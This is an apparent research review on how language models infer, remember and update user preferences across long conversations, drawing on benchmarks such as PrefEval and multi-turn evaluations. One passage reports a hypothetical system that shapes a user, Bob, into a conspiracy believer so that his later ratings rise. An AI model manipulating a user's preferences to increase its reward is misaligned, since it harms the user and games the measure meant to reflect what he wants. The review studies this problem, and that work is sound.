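# How well language models infer user preferences over long conversations, and what data would test it

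## What it takes to infer a preference from a conversation

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. A preference is what a person would choose or rate higher among the available options in a given context, so the same person may prefer long answers at her desk and short ones on a train. Assistants built on language models have to infer preferences whenever a user returns, because people rarely restate their preferences and those preferences change.

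Nadia, an invented user, is a hospital pharmacist who starts an evening statistics course in January and asks her assistant to explain things in detail, with every step shown. For six months she uses it for recipes, letters and a holiday, and says nothing more about how she likes things explained. In July, while asking for help with a staff rota, she mentions that she now runs the department and reads most messages on her phone between meetings. A few days later she asks how to tell whether a new supplier's error rate is really lower than the old one's. She now wants a three-line answer, but she never withdrew her January request, which calls for two pages.

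A turn is one message from Nadia and the reply to it. A session is a sitting of connected turns, and the history is all her sessions so far. Her January request is an explicit preference because she stated it outright. Her July wish for brevity is implicit, so the assistant must infer it from her circumstances. Other implicit preferences must be inferred from a user's choices or reactions. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested both forms in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, where users reveal some implicit preferences only through which of the assistant's suggestions they reject. Nadia's current preference is the one she holds when the assistant must answer, whatever she said earlier, so in July it is brevity.

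The assistant can access her history in a few ways. It can read past conversations directly in its context window, which is the text the model can take in at once, but six months of conversation may not fit. It can use retrieval, which searches the stored text for passages that resemble the present question and places them in the window. It can also use a memory system, which extracts facts about the user, keeps them as short notes, revises them, and adds the relevant ones to the window.

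### Four steps that can fail separately

To answer the supplier question well, the assistant has to notice the evidence of a preference, remember it, update its understanding of Nadia, and apply that understanding without a prompt from her. It can fail at any one of these steps even if it does the other three correctly.

The assistant fails to notice the preference if it treats the remark about phones and meetings as background to the rota and records nothing. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test of memory systems, gives a more obvious example. A user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, and the system records "Dislikes parrots".

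Retaining fails if the January request drops out of the context window, or if a memory system saves a note of it but later loses its details. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of where such systems go wrong, includes a user who had opened their own car maintenance shop. After an update, the stored note mentioned only a shop that had been a dream and involved hard work. Nadia's "wants every step of a statistical argument shown" could similarly be reduced to "is interested in statistics", which is true but leaves out the preference the model needs.

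The assistant can also keep both notes intact and still act on the older one. Retrieval makes this failure of updating likely, because the supplier question resembles Nadia's January messages about statistics far more than it resembles a remark about a rota. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which tests long-term memory in personalised agents, examined 25 wrong recommendations by the best-performing agent and traced 16 of them to outdated memories that the agent had not dropped. In one example, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

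Finally, the assistant may infer a preference correctly but not apply it. When asked how Nadia likes her answers now, it replies "short", but when asked about suppliers, it writes two pages. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of question and scores them separately. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how to tell this failure from the earlier ones. They wrote preferences for imaginary users, so they knew the right answers. They followed each preference with unrelated conversation, then a question to which a generic reply would violate it. On restaurant questions ten turns later, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, respected the preference 7% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to consider what the user had said raised that to 91%. The sentence did not repeat the preference, so the model must already have had it available. After 300 turns, Gemini scored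 only 5% even with the reminder, which suggests that it failed at an earlier step. At the same length, the reminder raised OpenAI's o1-preview from 14% to 98%, which suggests that it still had the preference available but had not been applying it.

A score on final answers alone would not show this, so Chen and colleagues checked what each memory system had extracted and revised after every session. A language model played simulated users from written profiles, and the script of each user's life supplied the right answers. Five of the six systems missed more than half of the revisions they should have made. Many of these misses happened because the system had never recorded the old fact and so had nothing to revise.

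### The hidden state and the ideal update

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. The user's state at conversation t, written u_t, is a list with one entry for each preference, and the assistant cannot see it. The visible history, H_t, is all conversations up to and including t. The reward, R(x, r; u_t), measures how well response r, in context x, suits a user in state u_t. The same two-page reply to the same supplier question would have earned a high reward in January and a low one in July, because u_t had changed.

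The assistant has only H_t. The best it can do is to weigh every possible state by its probability given the history, and choose the response r with the highest expected reward:

Σ_u P(u_t = u | H_t) · R(x, r; u)

A reward model, which scores responses in training by how well they should please a person, faces the same gap between H_t and u_t. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as an auction or a matching procedure. It would face the same gap if Nadia's assistant reported her preferences for her.

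Researchers cannot determine u_t from a real transcript alone either. To score a model, they need a ground truth, which they get by asking people about their preferences or by assigning preferences to simulated users in advance.

How should the belief P(u_t | H_t) move over time? In words: as time passes, discount the old belief by the chance that the preference has changed; when evidence arrives, shift towards whichever state made that evidence more likely. As a formula, with C_t for the newest conversation:

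P(u_t | H_t) ∝ P(C_t | u_t) · Σ P(u_t | u_{t−1}) · P(u_{t−1} | H_{t−1})

The sum, which runs over all the states the user might have been in before, does the discounting. The factor in front of it brings in the evidence. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out the case of two possible states and a fixed probability h of switching at each step. They had perceptual decisions in mind, but the arithmetic carries over to Nadia. Let b be the belief that she still wants detail. A silent month turns it into

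b′ = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)h

Suppose b starts at 0.9 and h is 0.1 a month. The belief falls to 0.82 after one month, 0.76 after two, and about 0.605 after six. The user then makes the remark about phones and meetings. If such a remark is three times as likely from someone who wants brevity as from someone who wants detail, the belief becomes 0.605 / (0.605 + 3 × 0.395), or about 0.34, and the assistant should now choose the short answer.

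The result depends heavily on h:

| | Preference never changes (h = 0) | h = 0.02 a month | h = 0.1 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, after the request | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| July, after six silent months | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| July, after the remark | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

An assistant that assumes fixed preferences would need three such remarks before it favoured brevity, while one that assumes a 10% monthly chance of change would need only one. Neither reasons badly given its assumption about how often people change, and only data on people can show which assumption is more accurate. A constant rate is also a simplification, because a new job is a better reason to expect a change than the passing of another month. A fuller model would raise h when Nadia mentions a new job.

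Some loss of confidence is therefore correct. If h is 0.1, the assistant's confidence should fall to 0.60 by July. Anything lower is underconfident, and an assistant still at 0.90 is overconfident. Glaze and colleagues show that under this rule, past evidence can never raise confidence above 1 − h before new evidence comes in. Here that limit is 90%, however often Nadia repeated herself in January. The assistant should still keep the record that she asked for detail in January, because that fact remains certain even as the inference that she still wants detail weakens.

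Even ideal inference leaves errors. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to 624 simulated travellers, each with fixed tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw only which of three flights the traveller picked. A program that applied the update rule exactly, with h at zero, predicted 58% of new choices after one round and 81% after five. A model that scored 81% would therefore be inferring as well as five choices allow. The language models fell far short of that. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both the first and last rounds, where guessing gives 33%. Most of the others, all of them older models by now, also gained little after the first round.

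A model can also go wrong when it turns its beliefs into a response. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Gemma that Qiu's group had trained on the travellers' true choices. They decoded the model's internal activity to estimate what each traveller wanted, and the estimate held more information than the model's recommendations used. This is another example of the fourth failure, an unapplied preference.

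When the assistant is unsure what a user prefers, the best reply is sometimes one that works fairly well either way. If a reply scores 1 when its length suits Nadia and 0 when it does not, the short answer scores 0.66 on average at a belief of 0.34. A short answer with an offer to show the working would beat both plain options if it scored 0.8 whichever length she prefers. Instead of waiting for more evidence, the assistant could also add to H_t through elicitation, which means learning a preference by asking questions or offering choices. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each answer from the user, and uses patterns learned from many people to guess from one answer how the user would respond to questions it has not asked.

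### Three kinds of drift

The term "preference drift" covers three processes that can look alike in a transcript, where the only sign may be that the assistant's answers no longer suit the user.

Nadia's promotion is a case of preference change, in which the user comes to want something different. Formally, u_t changes, and the belief about it should change too.

In estimation drift, the model's picture of the user becomes less accurate although the user has not changed. Suppose that Nadia was never promoted, and that in March the assistant wrongly remarked that she likes things brief. If the memory system stores the remark as a fact about her, later answers will get shorter even though her preferences are the same. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 144 constructed conversations of 15 turns, each with one false statement planted in the assistant's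 third reply. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with a memory system attached, the planted error raised the share of ordinary replies containing it by 58 percentage points on the next turn, but by only 4 points twelve turns on. Direct questions about the fact elicited the error for longer, so a conversation could look normal while the false statement was still in memory. Of the six kinds of error planted, those about preferences lasted longest in this model, while errors about plans lasted longest in a second model. Restoring the memory removed 70% of the remaining error, compared with 28% for restoring the conversation but not the memory.

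Estimation drift can start without a false statement. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model keeps condensing its own stored experience, the notes help at first but later make it perform worse than it would with no memory. On 33 tasks that the model could solve unaided, mean accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5% over ten rounds of rewriting. Those tasks did not concern anyone's preferences, but a note about Nadia could degrade in the same way if a model repeatedly condensed it.

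Induced change is a shift in the user's preference caused by what the assistant said or did. The evidence here comes from real people reporting their own choices. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The group sizes in their tests imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had picked the AI at the outset, so most of the gap seems to come from people who moved towards humans after talking with one. Their 28-day trial with 981 people is better evidence of the assistant's own effect. Daily conversations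 with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

Induced change raises a difficulty that the other two do not. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would rather it did not. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, after which he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, and at every step after the first it will correctly serve his current preference.

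## Why models stop acting on preferences stated earlier

Suppose Nadia was never promoted and still wants to see every step when she asks her statistics question in July. Her preference hasn't changed, so the assistant only has to act on one remark from January after a lot of unrelated text. Models from 2024 were mostly failing at this within ten turns, although they could usually still find the remark.

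### The PrefEval test

Much of the evidence comes from PrefEval, a benchmark built by Zhao and colleagues. It contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, across 20 topics such as hotels, diets, films and pets. In one pair, the user has a phobia of birds and asks for a good interactive pet for an apartment. In another, the user avoids silicones and asks for a make-up primer. The researchers selected the pairs by hand-checking and automatic ratings from about 10,000 that Claude 3 Sonnet had drafted for imaginary users.

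Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 test items:

- **Explicit:** the user states the preference in one sentence.
- **Choice-based:** the assistant offers four options and the user picks the only one that fits, for instance the one video game without pixel art.
- **Persona-driven:** the preference slips out during a conversation about something else. A school librarian planning a reading event mentions that she likes places with a café where she can get a gluten-free snack.

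The researchers separated the preference from the question with turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Ten turns come to about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and 300 turns to about 100,000. Strangers wrote these turns, so they contain no further clues about the user.

Claude 3 Sonnet then checked every reply for four kinds of error:

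| Error | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Unaware | Breaks the preference and mentions none |
| Invented preference | Names a preference the user does not have, and breaks the real one |
| Inconsistent | Names the right preference and breaks it anyway |
| Unhelpful | Breaks nothing, but gives no usable recommendation |

A reply passes only if it makes none of these errors. Even one unsuitable restaurant in a list counts as a violation, unless the reply acknowledges the preference and says how to avoid the conflict. When people graded samples of 100 replies for each form again, they agreed with the model's grades in 92% to 97% of cases.

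### Losing a preference and failing to use it

After ten turns, the six models tested on all topics followed explicit preferences 10% to 17% of the time. The paper's headline figure of under 10% better fits the two implicit forms of preference, where 11 of the 12 averages were below 10%. It also fits restaurant questions, on which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 7%.

Most of the decline came within the first five turns, when accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30%. That left little room for later filler to lower it further. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 8% after both 70 and 300 turns. This may be a floor, since a generic answer will occasionally suit the user by chance.

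The researchers tried four remedies. The reminder is the sentence described earlier, which tells the model to consider what the user has said. Retrieval copies the five most similar earlier exchanges next to the question. In self-critique, the model checks its own answer against the user's preferences and rewrites it. The last remedy shows the model five worked examples of reasoning from a preference to an answer. For Claude 3 Sonnet and explicit preferences, the share of replies that passed was:

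| | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Reminder | 99% | 87% | 55% |
| Retrieval | 92% | 78% | 70% |
| Self-critique | 93% | 63% | 22% |
| Worked examples | 79% | 34% | 26% |

After ten turns, the reminder raises the score from 13% to 99%, so in nearly all of the original failures the model could still find the preference but did not apply it. After 300 turns, the same reminder raises the score by 47 points but leaves it 45 points short of 100%. Retrieval does better than the reminder at that length, so in some of the remaining failures the model probably could not find the preference in 100,000 tokens of text. In a conversation of 100 turns, both Claude 3 models also followed a preference much less often when it appeared near the middle than at either end.

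Some low scores are harder to explain. On restaurant questions after 300 turns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2% both with and without the reminder. With the reminder, the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 36%, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been unable to find the preference. But replies from the Claude 3 models often included an apology for having no record of the user's preferences, which PrefEval marks as a failure. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar replies, part of its low score reflects a tendency to deny having such a record.

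### Why multiple-choice scores are higher

PrefEval also includes a multiple-choice version of each question, in which only one of the four options suits the user. After ten turns without help, the six models chose that option 42% to 74% of the time, while the replies they wrote themselves suited the user 10% to 17% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, which explains only part of the gap.

If the user with the bird phobia were choosing between a parakeet, a cockatiel, a canary and a cat, the three birds would remind the model of the phobia. The cat is also the only option that isn't a bird, so a model could pick it without having read about the phobia.

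*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the options themselves reveal the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly 56% of the time when it saw the benchmark's questions and options without any conversation. It scored 55% when it saw a single option and had to judge whether that would suit the user, where guessing gives 50%. PrefEval also sets one correct option against three incorrect ones, so its multiple-choice scores probably include some correct answers that models chose without using the preference. The scores are still somewhat useful for comparing models and methods, because their correlation with the open-ended scores is 0.73.

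### Extra preferences and extra training

Real users state more than one preference. When Zhao and colleagues scattered preferences on other topics through the conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet, with the reminder, followed the first preference more often, not less, as they added more. Two Mistral models showed the same trend.

In 100-turn conversations, models followed a preference more often when the user had earlier stated its opposite than when the user had stated no other preference. In three of four models, the contradiction helped more than an unrelated extra preference did. The researchers attribute this to both statements drawing attention to the same subject. For example, a user who asks for detailed summaries and later for concise ones has raised length twice. This is weak evidence that models can handle a change of mind, because the later statement was always the right one, so a model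 that favoured the most recent remark would have passed.

Fine-tuning, or further training, can replace the reminder. The same team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers it had given with the reminder, using 80% of the topics. On the remaining topics, with no reminder, the fine-tuned model did better than the original model with retrieval. The improvement carried over well to conversations with 70 turns of filler, though the training had used only ten. It carried over less evenly to implicit preferences, which the training had not included. On restaurant questions asked five turns later, the model's score rose from 2% to 55% for persona-driven preferences, but only from 4% to 14% for choice-based ones.

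The researchers then looked at attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Across 100 test examples, the share of attention on the preference rose by up to 4.97% after training, while attention to the rest of the conversation showed no clear pattern of change. This is consistent with the idea that the model had the preference available all along and learned to use it, but it doesn't show that the extra attention caused the better answers. The model attended to explicit and choice-based preferences in much the same way, so the attention results don't explain why implicit preferences are harder. The researchers suspect that the difficulty lies in working out what the user's choice implies.

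### Subtler hints and unstated preferences

PrefEval's implicit forms are not very subtle. The librarian says outright that she has a severe gluten intolerance. Guo and colleagues raised this objection and built RealPref, which has 100 simulated users with 13 preferences each, for a total of 1,300 preference-question pairs. GPT-4.1 wrote the users' profiles, life events and conversations, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

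The conversations include ten of each user's preferences, in four versions. In the first, the user states the preference directly, and in the second, the user mentions it during a longer chat. In the third, the user only implies it, for instance by wondering how anyone can drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the fourth, the preference emerges over several sessions, as when the user is willing to try a gym, later reports giving up, and later still enjoys a group dance class.

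These hints are clear enough that if a model misses one in a long history, it is not because the hint is too obscure. When people saw only the relevant passage, they chose the right option 96% to 98% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judging one option at a time, was right in at least 95% of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the open-ended replies from 1 to 5 on whether they recognised the preference, suited it and gave useful advice. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best of the seven models, but their grades fell on all three criteria each time the history grew, from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. They fell again when the researchers kept the total at 142,000 and moved much of the filler to the end, after the last hint. Distance from the question therefore lowers grades even when the amount of text stays the same. Both models also did better with direct statements than with passing mentions,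 and better with passing mentions than with either kind of hint.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent decline as the preferences became less explicit. Guo's team suggests that these models rarely used preferences in open-ended replies at all, so there was little room for a decline. True-or-false questions show the differences between models more directly. With a 37,000-token history and hints spread over several sessions, GPT-5 mini answered 82% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

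The other three preferences of each user never appear in the conversations, and the model must infer them from the rest. One user prefers street food to fine dining and quirky guesthouses to hotel chains, and she likes unconventional make-up. The assistant is supposed to infer that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters. All the models did worse on questions about unstated preferences than on questions about expressed ones. Even with a reminder, the two GPT-5 models scored lower on unstated preferences than they had on expressed preferences without a reminder.

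It is unclear how much of that drop reflects model error. GPT-4.1 proposed each link between preferences, and the researchers checked that it was reasonable, but plenty of people who eat street food also enjoy blockbusters. An assistant that doesn't infer a dislike of one from a taste for the other might be more accurate about real people than its score suggests.

### What the remedies cost

In Guo and colleagues' longer tests, a reminder added only 35 tokens to an input of about 147,000, although it made DeepSeek-V4-Pro's replies 46% longer. Retrieval added about 1,200 tokens and worked examples about 2,100. All three methods helped the GPT-5 models about equally with 142,000 tokens of history, but retrieval helped most at 247,000.

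A more serious problem is that the reminder can lead models to invent preferences. It implies that the user has said something relevant, and a model that cannot find it may make something up or refuse to answer. Zhao and colleagues saw both errors become more common as conversations grew longer. Self-critique could make answers to multiple-choice questions worse, because models that had lost track of the preference invented one while criticising their first answer, then switched to another option more or less at random. With retrieval, one of the Mistral models invented preferences less often, presumably because retrieval put the user's words next to the question.

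PrefEval probably understates this drawback, because all its questions have a relevant preference. Many ordinary questions have none, and a standing reminder would still prompt the model to look for one.

Retrieval works less well when no single passage contains the preference. Guo's team compared it with a memory system, Mem0, in a small test on histories of 142,000 tokens. When the preference was stated directly, replies scored about 4.5 out of 5 for recognising it with both methods. When hints were spread over several sessions, replies scored 3.7 with retrieval and 4.3 with Mem0. A note in Mem0 can combine the failed gym visits with the dance class, whereas retrieval returns the separate turns that most resemble the question. However, Mem0 requires a model to process the user's conversations in advance, even if no later question needs the notes.

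The newest PrefEval scores also favour stored notes. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, ran the multiple-choice version with 50 turns of filler, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32% | 26% |
| Retrieval | 47% | 32% |
| Mem0 | 58% | 46% |
| Han and colleagues' trained memory | 89% | 69% |

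The model did little better than guessing when given the full history. The trained memory, which learns from success and failure what to keep about each kind of user, nearly tripled both scores. Its advantage was larger for explicit preferences, so even an effective memory seems to capture stated preferences more reliably than hinted ones.

In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, build a user profile turn by turn and work from that instead of the transcript. It scored 79% on PrefEval's persona-driven conversations with about 3,000 tokens of filler. The same model scored 69% with a reminder, 68% with retrieval and 62% with no help. These scores appear to measure how well the system inferred the preference, whereas the original test graded the models' recommendations.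 That would help explain why Qwen3-4B scored 62% without help when the models in the original test scored only 6% to 11% on the same kind of conversation.

No PrefEval scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2026. A 2025 copy of the leaderboard in Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark* lists no model released after 2024. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests 54 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on implicit preferences in the daily records of 42 real users. Its tasks differ too much from PrefEval's for its results to extend the older trend, so the 2024 figures are best read as a record of older models.

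An assistant can also apply a stored profile too broadly. Nadia's profile might record that she wants every step explained, and an assistant that applied this everywhere would turn a one-line text to a colleague into a page. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) tests for this kind of harmful override with 64 text-rewriting tasks, each under several combinations of request and profile. *PairPref* (2026), which tests when a stored preference should shape the answer, lists other benchmarks that test for irrelevant use of memories, flattery, repetition and leaks of personal information.

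Automatic judges are poor at predicting whether people want their memories used in a given reply. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies, and GPT-5.2 predicted which one each person preferred. Its predictions were correct 58.1% of the time, while always guessing the more common choice would have scored 55.0%. Checking a reply against a written preference, as PrefEval's judge does, is a much easier task.

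### Why the scores are not everyday failure rates

To build PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues had five models answer candidate questions without seeing the user's preference, and gave priority to question-preference pairs where the answers violated the preference more often. PrefEval therefore estimates how often a model uses a preference when its usual answer would violate it. Estimating the failure rate in everyday use would also require knowing how often a question touches on a preference, and how often the usual answer would then violate it.

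How often a model violates a user's preferences depends partly on what the user asks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 20 of Nadia's questions touches on a preference she has stated, that the usual answer would violate it in a quarter of those cases, and that the model ignores her preference 90% of the time. The model would then violate her preference on 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 1%, of her questions. If a user on a restrictive diet mostly asks for recipes, so that half of his questions touch on the diet and the usual answer breaks it half the time, the same model would violate his preference on more than a fifth of his questions.

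The filler adds to the uncertainty because a real history would contain other remarks by the same person. The results on extra preferences suggest that these remarks could help the model, but some would be out of date and could mislead it.

The scores also don't reflect how much each failure matters. PrefEval counts a mistake as one failure whether the user dislikes floral patterns and asks about spring dresses or has a severe peanut allergy and asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand.

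## Early guesses, missing details and when to ask

In PrefEval, the user states a preference first and asks the question later. People often ask first, read the reply, and then add the details they left out. A model that guessed those details has to replace its guesses with what the user says. Models often fail to do this, even in conversations of a few turns.

Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Over the next few messages, she adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will get three hours. The right answer is five, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. To reach it, the model has to replace its earlier answer rather than add to it.

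### Cutting instructions into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) turned about 600 complete instructions, including the snowball problem, into conversations of this kind. GPT-4o split each instruction into pieces, which the researchers checked and edited. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later piece adds a detail. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, so the assistant could get a detail by asking about it. The researchers did not tell the assistant that more details would follow.

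The instructions came from existing benchmarks, which supplied the right answers or scoring rules. The tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. A conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the user had no more pieces of the instruction to give. The assistant could therefore make several attempts, but only one when it received the whole instruction in a single message. Its best attempt in a conversation counted.

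Cutting and rewording the instructions could have lowered scores by losing information. As a control, the researchers gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in one message. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models scored 95% as high as on the original instructions when they received all the pieces at once, but only 61% as high when the pieces were revealed turn by turn.

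This is the 39% drop in the abstract, a relative loss averaged over tasks and models. The mean score fell from about 67 to about 40 out of 100. The caption of the preprint's opening figure gives 35%, without defining a different measure. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) put 39% in that caption in the conference version, so the 35% was probably a mistake or an older estimate. The introductions to both versions also include a fall from 90% to 65%, which does not match the averages over all models and tasks.

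The researchers split the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, or roughly its score in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or between a good run and a bad one. Revealing the instruction piece by piece lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did in a given conversation depended heavily on chance. Reducing the randomness in their choice of words helped little, because one different word early on can change everything that follows. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's gap was 3 points with the full instruction and about 30 when it was revealed in pieces.

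Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to models answering too early, inventing the missing details and then relying on their own earlier attempts. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o became unreliable as soon as an instruction was split across two turns, and splitting it across more turns made little further difference.

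### What carries over to preferences

Most of these tasks do not involve taste. A database query is either right or wrong, while a reply can suit Nadia to varying degrees. One tool-calling example does include a preference. A user asks for a 35-minute playlist, names Taylor Swift and Maroon 5, then says that she prefers Taylor Swift and wants 20 minutes of her songs. But she states this preference as an exact number, which a program can check. The researchers did not test creative writing, and their simulated users always supplied every detail, which real users may not do.

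The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often an assistant misjudges someone's taste, but the mechanism could well be the same. If Nadia asks for a handout on medication errors, the model may assume it is for patients and word it simply. It may then keep that wording after she mentions that her pharmacists will read it. Nothing she said supports the simple wording, so the model would be treating its own first draft as evidence about her. This would be estimation drift within a single conversation.

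In a seventh task, translation, each turn added two more sentences to translate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole document at once, because new sentences left the earlier ones unchanged. A late remark that adds one item to a list should be similarly harmless. Preferences about the audience or the length are probably most at risk when stated late, because they affect everything the model has already written.

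### Is the information missing or badly used?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a different account of the cause. In their view, an early guess is a rational response to a vague request, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasion. The trouble is that the model misreads what this particular person means. They split the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, into two factors:

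P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here I is the user's intent, P(I | C) describes how the model infers that intent from the conversation C, and P(R | I) describes how it carries out an intent once it is clear. The paper argues that the ability to carry out a clear intent stays fairly stable, so the loss must come from inference. It also makes the stronger claim that people compress what they mean into short, ambiguous messages, so the missing details are not in C. The model then falls back on what an average user would want, and the paper argues that neither a larger model nor better training alone can close the gap.

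The proposed remedy places a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. A third model writes the rules for this rewriting by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. On four of Laban's tasks, GPT-5.2 scored over 90% when it received the full instruction at once, 48.5% when the instruction came in pieces over several turns, and 72.6% with the rewriting.

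The rewriting helps, but its success is evidence against the claim that the information was missing. In this test, a failed conversation ends only after the user has revealed every piece of information. When models receive those same pieces all at once, with nothing added, they lose only 5% of their score. The rewriting model has no special knowledge of the user either. Under its sample rules, it collects the figures and details the user gave and ignores the assistant's speculation. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the model usually has the facts. Adding the memory system Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points, and they conclude that the model had failed to work out how to apply the information it had.

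They also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models as evidence that scale does not help, but that figure appears to be the share of the score that Laban's models kept.

Two further conditions in Laban and colleagues' experiment help to locate the problem. In one, the user repeated all earlier pieces at every turn. In the other, the user restated everything in a final message. The average scores on four tasks were:

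| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 87 | 93 |
| All pieces in one message | 84 | 91 |
| Pieces in turn | 50 | 59 |
| Pieces in turn, repeated at every turn | 62 | 65 |
| Pieces in turn, restated at the end | 67 | 77 |

The final message in the last row contains the same information as the single message in the second row. Only the conversation before it differs, but GPT-4o scores 14 points lower in the last row and GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower. The earlier conversation therefore lowers scores in itself, in addition to the effect of spreading the details across messages.

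Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much of that harm comes from the model's own replies. They took finished conversations on similar tasks, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this fixed 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Some of the fixes may only be luck on the second attempt, although in 40 selected conversations, rerunning with the edited history did much better than rerunning with the original. Removing every reply doesn't suit every task. Tool calls improved in all five models, but code got worse in four, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping.

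In the same experiments, newer models still lost accuracy this way. When the pieces were revealed one after another, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 14 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5's by 16, compared with 19 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar loss on questions that require a model to combine several facts, and retrieval did not remove it.

When the conversation already contains the details, training can close much of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five models to wait or ask for details while a request was incomplete. They then gave one copy of each model all the details in one message and another copy the same details turn by turn, and trained the second copy to give final answers closer to the first's. On arithmetic problems, this recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Llama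 3.1 8B rose from 45% to 72%, matching its score when it received all the details at once, and learning to wait or ask accounted for 11 of those 27 points. The simulated users in these tests were cooperative.

The claim does hold where the user never gave the detail. If Nadia had not mentioned her phone or her meetings, the assistant could not have inferred her new wish from the transcript, however well it was trained. It would have had to guess, look elsewhere or ask.

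### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer should improve the reply by more than the question costs. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for assistants. If H is the history, r a possible reply, R its reward, y a possible answer and c the cost of asking, then the net value of a question is:

Σ_y P(y | H) · max_r E[R | H, y] − max_r E[R | H] − c

The first term is the expected reward of the best reply after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the expected reward of the best reply now. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a net value above zero.

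When Nadia asked about suppliers, the short answer had a 0.66 chance of suiting her, and so an expected score of 0.66. Asking "Short answer, or every step?" raises that to 1, so the question is worth up to 0.34. If the assistant can also offer to show the working, which scored 0.8, the question is worth only 0.20. Its value falls again if people sometimes give an answer that doesn't match what they would actually prefer:

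| Replies available | Chance of a misleading answer | Best score without asking | Score after asking | Most the question may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short or detailed | 0% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
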